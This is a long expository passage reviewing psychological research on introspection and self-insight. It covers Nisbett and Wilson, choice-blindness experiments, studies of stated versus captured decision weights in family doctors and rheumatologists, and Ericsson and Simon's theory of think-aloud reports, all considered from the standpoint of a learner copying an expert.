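In one experiment, people reversed cause and effect when they explained why they disliked someone. They watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent and was either warm and enthusiastic or rigid and distrustful of his students. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said that these features had made them dislike him. But most of those who saw the warm version found the same features attractive, so the dislike must have come first. The radiologists who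 reported different features on a chest film when the invented history changed may have been doing something similar. A learner who asked either group for their reasons would get details that the group had partly read into the case because of their verdict.

### What Nisbett and Wilson conceded

Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that they chose badly, because most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected to have no effect had one. These mistakes make the selection less one-sided than they intended. They also suggest that the two psychologists, relying on their own ideas about what influences people, did no better than their participants.

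They also admit that some of the answers may have been less wrong than they looked. A factor that doubles the frequency of an answer may still be a minor cause of it, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. The students who blamed the power saw had just heard the experimenter apologise for it, and may have been agreeing out of politeness. Shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice because they didn't want to look silly. The experiments also don't show that people could never report accurately. People might do better if they were interrupted in the middle of a judgement and had practised attending to their own thinking.

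Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more specific objection to the stockings experiment in a 2014 critical review. A shopper might work along the table from left to right, switching to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She would end up with the right-most pair, but she would be comparing quality throughout, and position would matter only because it decides which pair she examines last. If she denied choosing by position, she would be describing her procedure correctly. This seems a fair defence of the denial, but not of a claim that the right-most pair had a finer knit, since the pairs were identical.

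Position is still a used cue by our definition, because moving a pair along the table would change whether she chose it. So a person can describe her method sincerely, and even accurately, yet leave out something a learner would need to predict her choices.

### Asking people who weren't there

Correctly explaining one's own reaction doesn't prove that one introspected. If a guest says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people, she may only be repeating a common belief about why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that nobody she strongly dislikes was there. Nisbett and Wilson call such beliefs implicit causal theories. We learn some of them as explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing") and others by noticing, or thinking we notice, a pattern, such as always being grumpy after a bad round of golf. When we have no theory, we can invent one from an apparent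 similarity between the cause and the effect.

To check whether participants' reports depend on introspection, researchers describe the situation to people who were never in it and ask what would influence someone who was. If the outsiders' answers match the participants', the participants could have given theirs without introspection, because the outsiders did so without having experienced the situation.

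Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most thorough early version of this test. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file made clear that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader gave the applicant four different ratings and then said how these factors had influenced each one. The outsiders read no file and answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

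| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports compared with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | .84 | .14 |
| How intelligent | .99 | .94 |
| How flexible | .77 | .11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count. But the outsiders guessed just as well, and their guesses correlated .98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter standard for awareness, requiring a person's report to be more accurate than the guess of someone who knows only a general description of the situation.

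Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this position can't be proved wrong. The objection has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson take an inaccurate report as a sign that the person lacks access, and attribute an accurate one to a causal theory. They accept that people will sometimes be more accurate than outsiders, for example because a man knows that he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back, or knows what he was paying attention to. But they count this as private knowledge of the mind's content, not as access to its processes. It is hard to think of a result that they would have to accept as access to a process, and Smith and Miller complain that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly can't report.

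For a learner, the distinction between content and process matters much less. If a doctor knows that a patient's liver results worried her, she can tell the learner what he wants to know, even if she doesn't know how that worry led to her decision.

Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them. Even without the reanalysis, the low correlations in the table are weak evidence that readers lacked this access. Each correlation is based on only five factors, and with so few points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .14 runs from about −.85 to .91.

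Another weakness is that the figures are averages across readers. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how the spilled coffee affected any one reader. If it made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less, and each reported her own reaction correctly, the averages would hide both the opposite reactions and the accuracy of the reports. People can easily react in opposite ways to the same information, as the Plymouth doctors did to smoking.

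But participants and outsiders agreed in other experiments too. Students who read the version of *Rabbit, Run* without the extra descriptions predicted the same non-existent effects that the other readers reported. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear what sounds like someone having an epileptic seizure, the less likely any one of them is to help. Their participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them, and people who had only read about the experiments also said it would make no difference.

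In a 1988 review, the British psychologist Peter White argued that the accuracy of people's explanations is a poor test of introspective access. Somebody can guess correctly without access, or have access and then forget. But an accurate explanation is useful to a learner whether or not it came from introspection, especially if he doesn't share the expert's theories and couldn't have guessed it.

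### Swapped photographs

Comparing groups can show that a factor influenced some people, but it can't show that a particular person gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show that individual people gave false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

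Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Most people went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

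Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and of swapped ones. A learner therefore can't use confidence or detail to pick out the true explanations.

Johansson's group found the same blindness in shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers sampled what was supposed to be their chosen jar again while explaining their choice, and they detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the team swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half the time.

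Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment with the faces had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. Psychologists now call the effect choice blindness. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later experiments have found that many participants still miss the change when researchers take attention, engagement with the task and social effects into account.

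The experiment doesn't show that people also make up the reasons for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility, but describe it as a radical reading. People who are handed a photograph and asked why they chose it will naturally look at it and find something to like. If it is the wrong photograph, their answer can only describe the wrong face, but if it is the right one, they may well find the feature that attracted them in the first place. The experiment can't be used to measure how often that happens, because nobody knows what the true reasons were.

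Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the earlier results were partly due to the method of questioning. They repeated the experiment with photographs from Johansson's group and again swapped three of the fifteen. For two of the swaps, they asked for reasons in the usual way, and participants noticed the swap about as rarely as before. For the third, they gave the photograph back face down and interviewed the participant before letting her turn it over.

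The interviewer asked each participant what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling at the moment of choosing, and steered them away from general comments and justifications. The interviewer also watched for signs that they were reliving that moment, such as slower speech or unfocused eyes. After these interviews, participants detected the swap 80% of the time.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but can become aware of it with expert guidance. The result supports a more modest claim, because participants had to recall the chosen face before they saw the wrong one, and a better memory of the face would be enough for them to notice the trick. A participant could know that the photo showed the wrong woman and still be mistaken about what they had liked in the face they chose.

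Even so, the experiment shows that people often retain a memory of their choice that ordinary questions don't bring out. If a learner hands a doctor a patient's file and asks why she withheld the drug, she may describe the file in front of her instead of recalling her decision. The learner would do better to ask what she remembers of the decision before showing her the file again.

### Choosing a home to rent

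The most favourable evidence about self-knowledge comes from experiments that closely resemble judgement analysis. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked Americans to make a hundred choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films described in the same way, and had to watch the trailer of one they picked. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to report it.

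Morris and colleagues then estimated the weight that each person's choices gave to each attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts, which people can combine:

- deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

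Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum. Finally, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether each shortcut described what they had done.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
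| The same, counting only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| People who were right about all three shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These figures for the weights are high, and higher than experts expected. When Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of .44 on average. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted more. People knew less about their method than about their weights, although they still did two or three times as well as random guessing, which would be right one time in six.

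The lower rows of the table show that most of the accuracy remained when the researchers removed the simplest cases, and when they looked only at the attributes that mattered most to each person. These checks address two easy ways to get a high score. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, and anyone who does this and correctly names the attribute gets a perfect correlation. Someone could also score well just by knowing which attributes she had ignored.

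Morris and colleagues then ran a harder version of the observer test. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a general description of the situation. Here, each observer saw all of one participant's choices and received a bonus for accurately describing that person's weights and method. The participants received no such bonus.

Observers' answers still correlated less well with the estimated weights, at about .63 for homes and .32 for films. For homes, the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' did, and for films, five times as much. So people knew something about their own choices that they couldn't have got from general theories about house-hunting, and that other people couldn't easily work out by studying the choices.

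Participants could have explained their choices accurately without observing the decision process itself. A woman might know from experience that she hates small homes, and infer that size must have counted heavily. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers who resembled their partner in age, background and so on did no better than other observers. They accept that neither result settles the matter. Again, the distinction makes little difference to a learner, because it is useful to learn that she hates small homes whether she has just observed this in herself or has known it for years.

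The experiment can't show that a person's report is better than her choices, because the report is judged against those choices. A learner who already had a hundred well-designed choices from the same person would gain little by asking her for weights. But each choice took at least seven seconds, so a hundred take about twelve minutes at minimum. Rating nine attributes is much quicker and gives the learner a good first guess about which cues to test.

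That guess would be much better for some people than for others, because individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread must be noise, since each person's correlation is calculated from only nine attributes. Morris and colleagues also measured reasoning ability, attention and people's own opinion of how well they understand themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. A learner therefore can't find out which experts know their own policies by asking them how well they understand themselves.

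### From lay people to experts

The findings of Nisbett and Wilson and those of Morris and colleagues on accuracy conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is easy to notice, it is a plausible cause, and there are few other plausible causes. Choosing a home to rent from a table of nine labelled attributes meets the first two conditions very well, because the attributes are on the screen, size and traffic are plainly good reasons, and the questionnaire lists all the attributes again. The position of a pair of stockings, or a cord that someone brushes against, meets neither condition. If Morris and colleagues had asked whether people favoured the home on the right, the answers might have been much less accurate.

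Nisbett and Wilson argue that people also explain themselves less well after a delay, because they forget what was present and give a stereotyped reason instead. They add that people are especially likely to miss the influence of the order in which they see things, of tone of voice and posture, for which we have few words, and of things that didn't happen, such as a friendly remark that nobody made. People also tend to dismiss any cause that seems too small for its effect. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked overheated bedrooms and smoking before bed.

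Most of this list has counterparts in a clinic. A moderately ill patient may seem well to a doctor who has just seen someone much sicker. She may become suspicious because a man in pain doesn't ask for anything, or because of how he sits. A learner who relied on her explanations would probably miss all of these influences. He shouldn't mind missing the effect of the order of patients, which she would like to be rid of herself, but how a man sits could be the best thing she has to teach. Unreported influences therefore include both faults that nobody should copy and skills that a learner needs, and laboratory experiments have concentrated on the faults.

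Paper patients are the most favourable case for a doctor's self-report because their cues are few, explicit and labelled, much like the attributes of the homes. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to report when they are not set out in a table, as they are not in a consultation. They add that people may not want to know about or admit the social biases in their choices, which would apply to a doctor who is exasperated by obese patients.

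Experts differ from the participants in these experiments mainly because they have been taught which information should count. When Nisbett and Wilson looked for evidence of accurate self-report, almost all they found outside simple learning experiments came from clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose stated weights corresponded at least partly to the weights estimated from their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training. A clinical psychologist learns that a high score on the schizophrenia scale of a personality test indicates severe illness, and could have said so before seeing any patients. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate wherever a profession has clear rules and its members get regular feedback on whether they are following them, as when mechanics work out why a car won't start.

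Doctors who prescribe preventive drugs have plenty of rules but little of that feedback, because a patient who never has a heart attack looks the same whether or not the drug was needed. Training may even make doctors' reports worse in one respect. It teaches them many accepted reasons, more than someone choosing a home would have, and they can sincerely cite reasons they didn't use, as many of the Plymouth doctors did.

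Nisbett and Wilson recommend comparing an expert's report of her weights with other predictions of them, to separate what she knows about herself from what she learned in training. Researchers could ask for her weights before she has seen the cases, or ask what weights she was taught or thinks a colleague uses. If her account of a colleague predicts her own decisions as well as her account of herself does, she has reported her profession's theory. A learner with no medical training would still learn a good deal from that theory, but not how she differs from her colleagues, which may be why he chose to copy her.

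## Clinicians' stated reasons compared with their decisions

Once researchers have captured a doctor's policy, they can compare it with her own account. The weights she reports are her stated policy, and the degree to which they match her captured policy is called self-insight. Harries measured self-insight in the family doctors of Plymouth and Cornwall, who used only four or five cues each on average. When these doctors said a cue hadn't mattered, they were usually right. But they also gave high ratings to many cues that had no detectable effect on their marks.

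Harries questioned each doctor after the last patient. With a list of the cues in view, the doctors said which end of each cue's range would make them more likely to prescribe, other things being equal. They then rated how much the cue influenced their decisions, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (the maximum), and could give several cues the same rating.

Other researchers have asked people to divide 100 points among the cues, to share out the segments of a pie chart, or to compare the cues two at a time. The method seems to matter little. In a 1975 study covered in Harries's review, Cook and Stewart tried seven methods on people judging graduate school applications from seven cues. The stated weights accounted for 49% to 58% of the variation in the judgements, depending on the method, while regression accounted for 67% to 76%.

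### Two scores for one doctor

One way to score self-insight is to correlate a doctor's ratings with her captured weights. Another is to put her ratings into a formula as if they were the weights, use it to predict her marks, and see how much of the variation it accounts for. If the cues are uncorrelated and everything is measured in standard deviations, this share is

$$R_s^2 = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\,\beta_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

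where $w_i$ is her rating of cue $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its captured weight.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose Dr Allen judges patients from three cues and relies on them almost equally, while Dr Baker sees thirteen cues and uses only cholesterol:

| | Dr Allen | Dr Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Captured weights | .6, .5, .5 | .8 for cholesterol, 0 for the other twelve |
| Ratings | 8, 9, 9 | 10 for cholesterol, 5 for each of the others |
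| Correlation between ratings and captured weights | −1 | 1 |
| Variation in marks that the captured weights predict | 86% | 64% |
| Variation in marks that the ratings predict | 84% | 16% |

Dr Allen's ratings put her cues in the wrong order, which gives her the worst possible correlation. But her errors are tiny, and her ratings predict her marks almost as well as the captured weights do. Dr Baker gets a perfect correlation because cholesterol ranks above the other cues in both lists, and the correlation doesn't measure how far above. When we use his ratings as a formula, twelve irrelevant cues together outweigh cholesterol.

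A learner who plans to act on what a doctor says should care more about how well her ratings predict her decisions. No set of weights will predict an erratic doctor's decisions well, however well she understands how she makes them. Researchers therefore compare the ratings' predictions with those of weights estimated from her decisions, and sometimes with those of a formula that weights every cue equally.

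### Ten cues in words and four in practice

The Plymouth doctors scored as follows:

| Judgement | Doctors | Correlation between ratings and captured weights | Variation the ratings predict | Variation the captured weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drug | 33 | .66 | 21% | 42% |
| Migraine prevention | 34 | .69 | 36% | 64% |
| HRT | 12 | .67 | 27% | 47% |

The correlations in Cornwall were similar, at .69 for prescribing and .68 for the risk of heart disease. Harries calls this moderate self-insight. The ratings in her study carry a plus or minus sign, so part of each correlation comes simply from the doctors knowing the direction of each cue's effect.

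The ratings accounted for little more than half as much of the variation in the doctors' marks as the captured weights did. This comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because the captured weights were fitted by regression to the same marks, and with thirteen cues some of the fit is due to chance. A standard correction for this lowers the 42% for the lipid task to about 35%. But in earlier studies that tested both sets of weights on new cases, the stated weights still did worse.

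The doctors' mistakes are easier to see cue by cue. For the lipid task, Harries's figures give these counts out of 33:

| Cue | Doctors who said it had influenced them | Doctors whose marks it detectably influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| Hypertension | 31 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Smoking | 29 | 14 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 27 | 6 |
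| Attitude to treatment | 26 | 16 |
| Age | 25 | 10 |
| Weight | 25 | 8 |
| Sex | 24 | 5 |
| Compliance with advice on diet | 22 | 8 |
| Personality | 13 | 2 |
| Occupation | 10 | 3 |

On average, doctors said they had used nearly ten cues, but regression detected about four. Some doctors may also have been wrong about the direction of a cue's influence. For example, eleven said that smoking made them more likely to prescribe, but regression detected this effect for only three.

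Part of the gap arises because the statistical test could easily miss a small effect in 130 patients, and a small effect is all a doctor was claiming by giving the patient's sex a rating of 1. Harries therefore also did a count that included only ratings above five. The doctors still gave these high ratings to about two and a half more cues than had detectably influenced them. In the migraine task, the excess was a little over one cue.

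Low ratings were more trustworthy than high ones. When Harries plotted each rating against the captured weight of the same cue, cues with low ratings had weights near zero, while cues with high ratings had weights anywhere from zero to very large. A doctor who denied using a cue was likely to be right, because most of the thirteen cues had no detectable effect on any given doctor's decisions. A learner can still use these denials to shorten the list of cues to test.

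The gap between stated and captured weights was much larger for some cues than for others, but it did not differ significantly between doctors. In the migraine task, 30 of the 34 doctors said that whether the patient missed work had mattered, but it detectably influenced only nine. The doctors tended to underrate attack frequency, which had by far the largest captured weight. For HRT, five of the twelve doctors said that they were more likely to prescribe to younger women. None of them detectably were, and five doctors were more likely to prescribe to older women.

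### Agreeing in words

Doctors who disagree about patients may still give similar accounts of how they judge them. To measure this, Harries used each doctor's weights to predict a mark for every patient, and then calculated how well the predictions for different doctors agreed. Her measure, Kendall's W, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement:

| Judgement | Actual marks | Marks predicted from captured policies | Marks predicted from stated policies |
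|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drug, Plymouth | .25 | .46 | .62 |
| Migraine prevention | .56 | .76 | .75 |
| HRT | .37 | .53 | .63 |
| Lipid-lowering drug, Cornwall | .36 | .54 | .65 |
| Risk of heart disease, Cornwall | .39 | .62 | .82 |

The doctors' actual marks agree least because they include each doctor's inconsistency, which a formula removes. Comparing the two kinds of prediction is more informative. In every task except migraine, predictions based on the doctors' stated reasons agreed more across doctors than predictions based on their decisions.

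Some of that difference may be an artefact. Each captured weight is estimated with some error, which makes doctors look more different from one another than they are. And if all the doctors say they use most of the cues, in the direction that medical training would suggest, their formulas will give similar answers even if their ratings differ quite a lot. But there can be real differences between doctors who give similar accounts, as two examples from Kirwan and colleagues show.

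Two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients each judged the severity of arthritis in 50 patients described on paper. They had five pieces of information about each patient, including pain, morning stiffness and the patient's own overall assessment. The two doctors described their policies in much the same way, but the policies captured from their judgments were quite different, because one relied heavily on the patient's assessment and the other ignored it. A trainee could not have worked out from the descriptions alone why the doctors disagreed about certain patients.

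The other example is of two doctors who diagnosed middle-ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. The captured rule for one doctor was to diagnose an infection if the eardrum was red. The other doctor's rule also included eardrums that were pink or had visibly swollen blood vessels. The rules the doctors described were slightly more complicated, and fitted their diagnoses well (87% and 84%, compared with 91% and 88% for the captured rules). But the described rules implied that the two would agree about 80% of cases, while the captured rules implied only 58%. A learner who compared the doctors' descriptions would therefore have greatly overestimated how much they agreed.

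### Better and worse results from other clinicians

Kirwan and colleagues discuss 89 rheumatologists who showed much less self-insight than the family doctors. Their captured policies accounted for 73% of the variation in their judgements, but the weights they stated accounted for only about 40%. According to Harries, weighting all the cues equally would have predicted the judgements of 49 of the 89 doctors better than their stated weights did, so a learner would have done better to ignore what those 49 said about which cues mattered more.

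Letting doctors explain themselves at greater length did not help. According to Harries, researchers interviewed four rheumatologists about their policies and turned their descriptions into detailed rules. These rules accounted for 34% of the variation, while regression formulas accounted for 88%. The sample is very small, but the gap is large.

Physicians judging depression did better. In 1981 Fisch, Hammond, Joyce and O'Reilly studied 15 physicians who assessed depressed patients and prescribed for them, and asked the physicians to state their weights on a pie chart. Harries reports a fit of 49% for the stated weights, 75% for the captured weights and 25% for equal weights. Since the stated weights fit about twice as well as equal weights, these doctors evidently knew something about which cues counted more, which can't be said of most of the rheumatologists.

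Some individual clinicians have done even better. According to Harries, Chaput de Saintonge and Hattersley found good self-insight in some of the six doctors they studied deciding on antibiotics for ear infections. In a 1988 study of doctors judging changes in arthritis, 15 scored above .8. Outside medicine, average correlations have ranged from .20, for students rating jobs, to .86, in one group studied by Luckett and Hirst.

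A doctor can score high without understanding her own judgments better than her colleagues do. Most people spread their ratings fairly evenly over the cues, so the ratings of a doctor who also uses the cues evenly will predict her marks well. A colleague who gives the same ratings but relies mainly on a few cues could score badly. In the HRT task, doctors who used more cues also seemed to know themselves better (a correlation of .66), which fits this explanation. But there were only twelve doctors, and the same correlation was close to zero for the lipid task.

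### Picking out one's own policy

Perhaps the doctors knew their policies but could not put them into numbers, just as people can often recognise a face they couldn't describe. Reilly and Doherty tested this idea with students who judged job offers and possible room-mates. They showed each student a collection of captured policies, including the student's own, and the students picked out their own far more often than chance would predict.

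Harries tried this with 32 of the Plymouth doctors about ten months after they had judged the patients. She gave each doctor twelve cards, each with a bar chart of one doctor's captured weights, and asked them to pick the three most likely to be their own. She then did the same with twelve stated policies. A doctor who chose at random would include their own card a quarter of the time.

| | Lipid-lowering drug | Migraine prevention | HRT |
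|---|---|---|---|
| Found their own captured policy | 17 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 1 of 8 |
| Found their own stated policy | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 4 of 9 |

The lipid and migraine results are better than chance, so the doctors did recognise their own policies to some extent. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports that they were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the "captured" policies the researchers had calculated. This is surprising, because the doctors had chosen the numbers behind their stated policies themselves. They may have had a small advantage with the stated policies, since in the lipid task twelve doctors made their stated policy their first choice and only seven did so with their captured policy.

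Reilly and Doherty did find, in three of the four versions of their 1992 experiment, that students were better at recognising their stated policies than their captured ones. In the fourth, students were very good at both. Reilly and Doherty suggest that a student might recognise a stated policy by remembering an unusual number they had given to a cue. Few doctors would remember a number ten months later. Medical training may also have made the doctors' statements more alike than the students' statements about what they wanted in a room-mate.

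Harries expected doctors to find their own policies harder to pick out when they resembled the others on the table, but for the stated policies she found the opposite. One of her explanations is that all the doctors looked for the card closest to accepted practice. Those who had described accepted practice would then have found their own card even if they didn't remember what they had said or know what they had done.

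Recognition above chance also requires very little knowledge. If a doctor knows one fact about her policy that rules out six of the twelve cards, three guesses among the remaining six will succeed half the time, which is close to the 57% that Harries found for captured lipid policies. When Reilly and Doherty asked their students how they had chosen, more than half said they had looked for the cue they considered most important, and 16% said they had discarded policies that used a cue they knew they had ignored. The Plymouth doctors' ratings already contained that sort of knowledge. The ratings of doctors who found their captured lipid policy were only slightly more accurate than those of doctors who didn't (.68 against .63), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

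Harries therefore rejected the idea that the doctors had self-insight that they couldn't state. Her results don't support it, but the test followed a ten-month delay and involved only a few guesses, so it could have missed a moderate amount of hidden knowledge. She also describes two other relevant experiments. In 1983 Ekegren found that people could explain their policies to one another well enough for the listener to reproduce their judgements, so conversation may convey something that ratings leave out. In 1989 Mathews and others had people learn a task without being taught its rules and then instruct a partner. The partners did better than chance and improved over time, but never did as well as their instructors.

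### Why the ratings are wrong

The doctors' ratings were more even across the cues than their captured weights, but this doesn't fully explain the mismatch between the two. Similarly, in one study of students judging nations from four cues, 98% said they used all four, but only 26% did. If the doctors had put the cues in the right order and only misjudged the distances between them, the mismatch should disappear when only the order is compared. When Harries made this comparison, the correlations were no better, at .59 for the lipid task and .64 for migraine. A general habit of giving generous ratings also wouldn't explain why so many of the mistaken claims were about hypertension and family history and hardly any were about cholesterol.

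A doctor's rating of a factor may also look too high because the regression formula is too simple. Suppose a doctor never prescribes to patients who oppose treatment, and considers family history carefully for everyone else. A weighted sum would give family history only a modest weight, because it has no effect on her decisions for patients who oppose treatment. She could still reasonably give it a high rating, since it matters a great deal in her other decisions.

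Harries tested this on the Cornish doctors by fitting more complicated formulas, several of them based on the doctors' own descriptions. For example, she let well-controlled and poorly controlled diabetes have separate effects, and let the patient's attitude to treatment alter the effect of every other cue. At least one of these changes improved the fit to 21 of the 36 doctors' judgments about whether to prescribe. If the simple formula was to blame, these 21 doctors' ratings should have been less accurate than those of the other 15, but the ratings were not significantly less accurate. One doctor had told her that he would refuse the drug to anyone who opposed it, whatever the other cues, but letting attitude alter the other cues' effects did not make the formula fit his decisions any better.

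She rejected this explanation too, though she accepts that nobody can test every possible formula. Her formulas could miss a cue that matters only in rare combinations. Such cues seem unlikely to explain most of the errors, because the doctors whose marks fitted a weighted sum well overrated cues too.

The doctors may also have misunderstood the question, taking "important" to mean clinically serious. A family history of heart disease is serious whether or not it affects a prescription. The Cornish study tested this explanation using doctors' judgements of heart disease risk. A cue that a doctor considers serious should raise her estimate of the risk, so the two meanings coincide and the over-rating should disappear, but it persisted. All 36 doctors said that family history had influenced their risk judgements, but it detectably influenced only 21. Twenty-nine said that heavy drinking had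 increased the risk they saw, but it detectably did so for only five.

Harries found most support for the explanation that doctors partly report the policy they think they ought to follow. They may believe that a good doctor takes ten things into account, and try to do so, but manage to combine only four. This would explain why their accounts agree better than their decisions do. It would also explain why the Cornish doctors' stated weights for prescribing and for risk resembled each other more (.33) than their captured weights for the two tasks did (.21). Nisbett and Wilson's implicit causal theories, learned in this case through medical training, would produce the same pattern.

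The evidence for an ideal policy is still indirect, since Harries never asked the doctors what an ideal doctor would do. The doctors also can't all have had the same ideal in mind, because in Plymouth eighteen said that smoking made them less likely to prescribe and eleven said it made them more likely. Reilly and Doherty found that people give different ratings before and after the task, so they aren't simply reciting what they already believed, and something about judging the cases affects their answers. Harries thinks it may be a memory of which cues the doctors looked at, and she tested this by recording which information they asked for.

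### Copying what the doctor says

A learner who adopts a doctor's stated policy will respond to information that the doctor disregards. For example, two patients might differ only in that one has hypertension and a family history of heart disease. A learner who believes what most Plymouth doctors said will be noticeably more likely to give the drug to the patient with these risk factors, but most of the doctors would have rated the two patients about the same. The learner may also miss how the doctor differs from her colleagues, because doctors' accounts of their decisions are more alike than the decisions themselves.

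The rule doctors say they use isn't necessarily better medicine than the one they follow when busy, even though they would probably rather have students copy it. Harries compared the Cornish doctors' weights for the risk of heart disease with those of a commercial risk calculator, which used equations from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The doctors' stated weights and the weights captured from their decisions both had an average correlation of −.09 with the calculator's.

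The calculator used only six of the twelve cues, so it is a poor standard for judging the doctors' policies as a whole. But it gave age the most weight and rated older patients as being at greater risk, whereas 17 of the 36 doctors said younger patients were at greater risk. Some of these doctors may have been thinking of lifetime risk, but a student who followed what they said would still have learned to rate a man of 35 as being at greater risk than an otherwise identical man of 60.

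The stated policy is most useful to a learner who has only a few cases. Regression needs at least fourteen patients to determine thirteen weights and an intercept, so with fewer, the learner may do better with the doctor's ratings, at least for the direction of each cue's effect. Knowing other doctors' mistakes may also help. If family doctors generally over-rate family history, the learner has reason to doubt this doctor's high rating of it before she has judged any cases.

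## Thinking aloud and structured interviews

The doctors who rated cues for Harries had to summarize a hundred or more decisions after making the last one. A learner could make the task easier by asking a doctor to think aloud while she decides about one patient, or by taking her back through a single case she remembers well.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, propose a theory of when people can answer such requests accurately. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to or has just attended to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and she can report these directly. Long-term memory holds much more, but she has to search it and can only guess at what she doesn't find.

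### Thoughts that leave a trace

Suppose we ask someone to multiply 17 by 45 aloud. She will probably mention carrying a 3 and then say "315", because she has to keep those numbers in mind to use them. If we ask her to add 3 and 4, she will just say "seven", because she retrieves the answer in one step and has nothing else to report.

According to Ericsson and Simon, recognition works like the second sum. When we recognise a friend, his name reaches short-term memory, but the features that identified him do not. Practice has a similar effect on tasks that used to take several steps. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs about ten times as fast as the uncompiled version but does not store its intermediate results. A beginner may therefore be able to report steps that an expert can't.

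Much of an experienced doctor's diagnosis is recognition. If she has seen hundreds of cases of shingles, she may recognise the rash before she has considered its position or its blisters. If someone asks how she knew, she can look again and list the textbook features, but that list comes from the second look. With an unfamiliar rash, she may weigh two diagnoses for several minutes, and then her speech can follow her reasoning quite well. She may do both in one consultation, seeing at once that a child is seriously ill and then working out the dose step by step. A recording of her thinking aloud would show the learner how she worked out the dose, but very little about what alarmed her.

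Chess players also tend to report only part of what they use to choose a move. Luchins describes how masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but remember random arrangements of pieces little better. The usual explanation is that a master has learned to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 meaningful patterns. Masters also calculate a few moves ahead, and they can talk about these calculations. But Ericsson and Simon report that players tend not to mention a pattern when it leads them directly to a move.

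The wording of the request matters too. Someone told to "say what you are thinking" only has to report the contents of short-term memory, whereas someone told to "say why you did that" may have to report a connection they never considered. In one experiment, children played on a wheel of fortune while pictures signalled whether they would win or lose. One boy could predict the result from the pictures but said he didn't know how they differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the pictures. Ericsson and Simon think that many of the false explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's review arose this way, because the questions were about things the participants had never attended to.

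Leading questions weaken the evidence further. If the learner asks "Did family history matter?", the doctor can say yes without remembering anything about the patient. If the doctor mentions family history unprompted while deciding, she must at least have thought of it.

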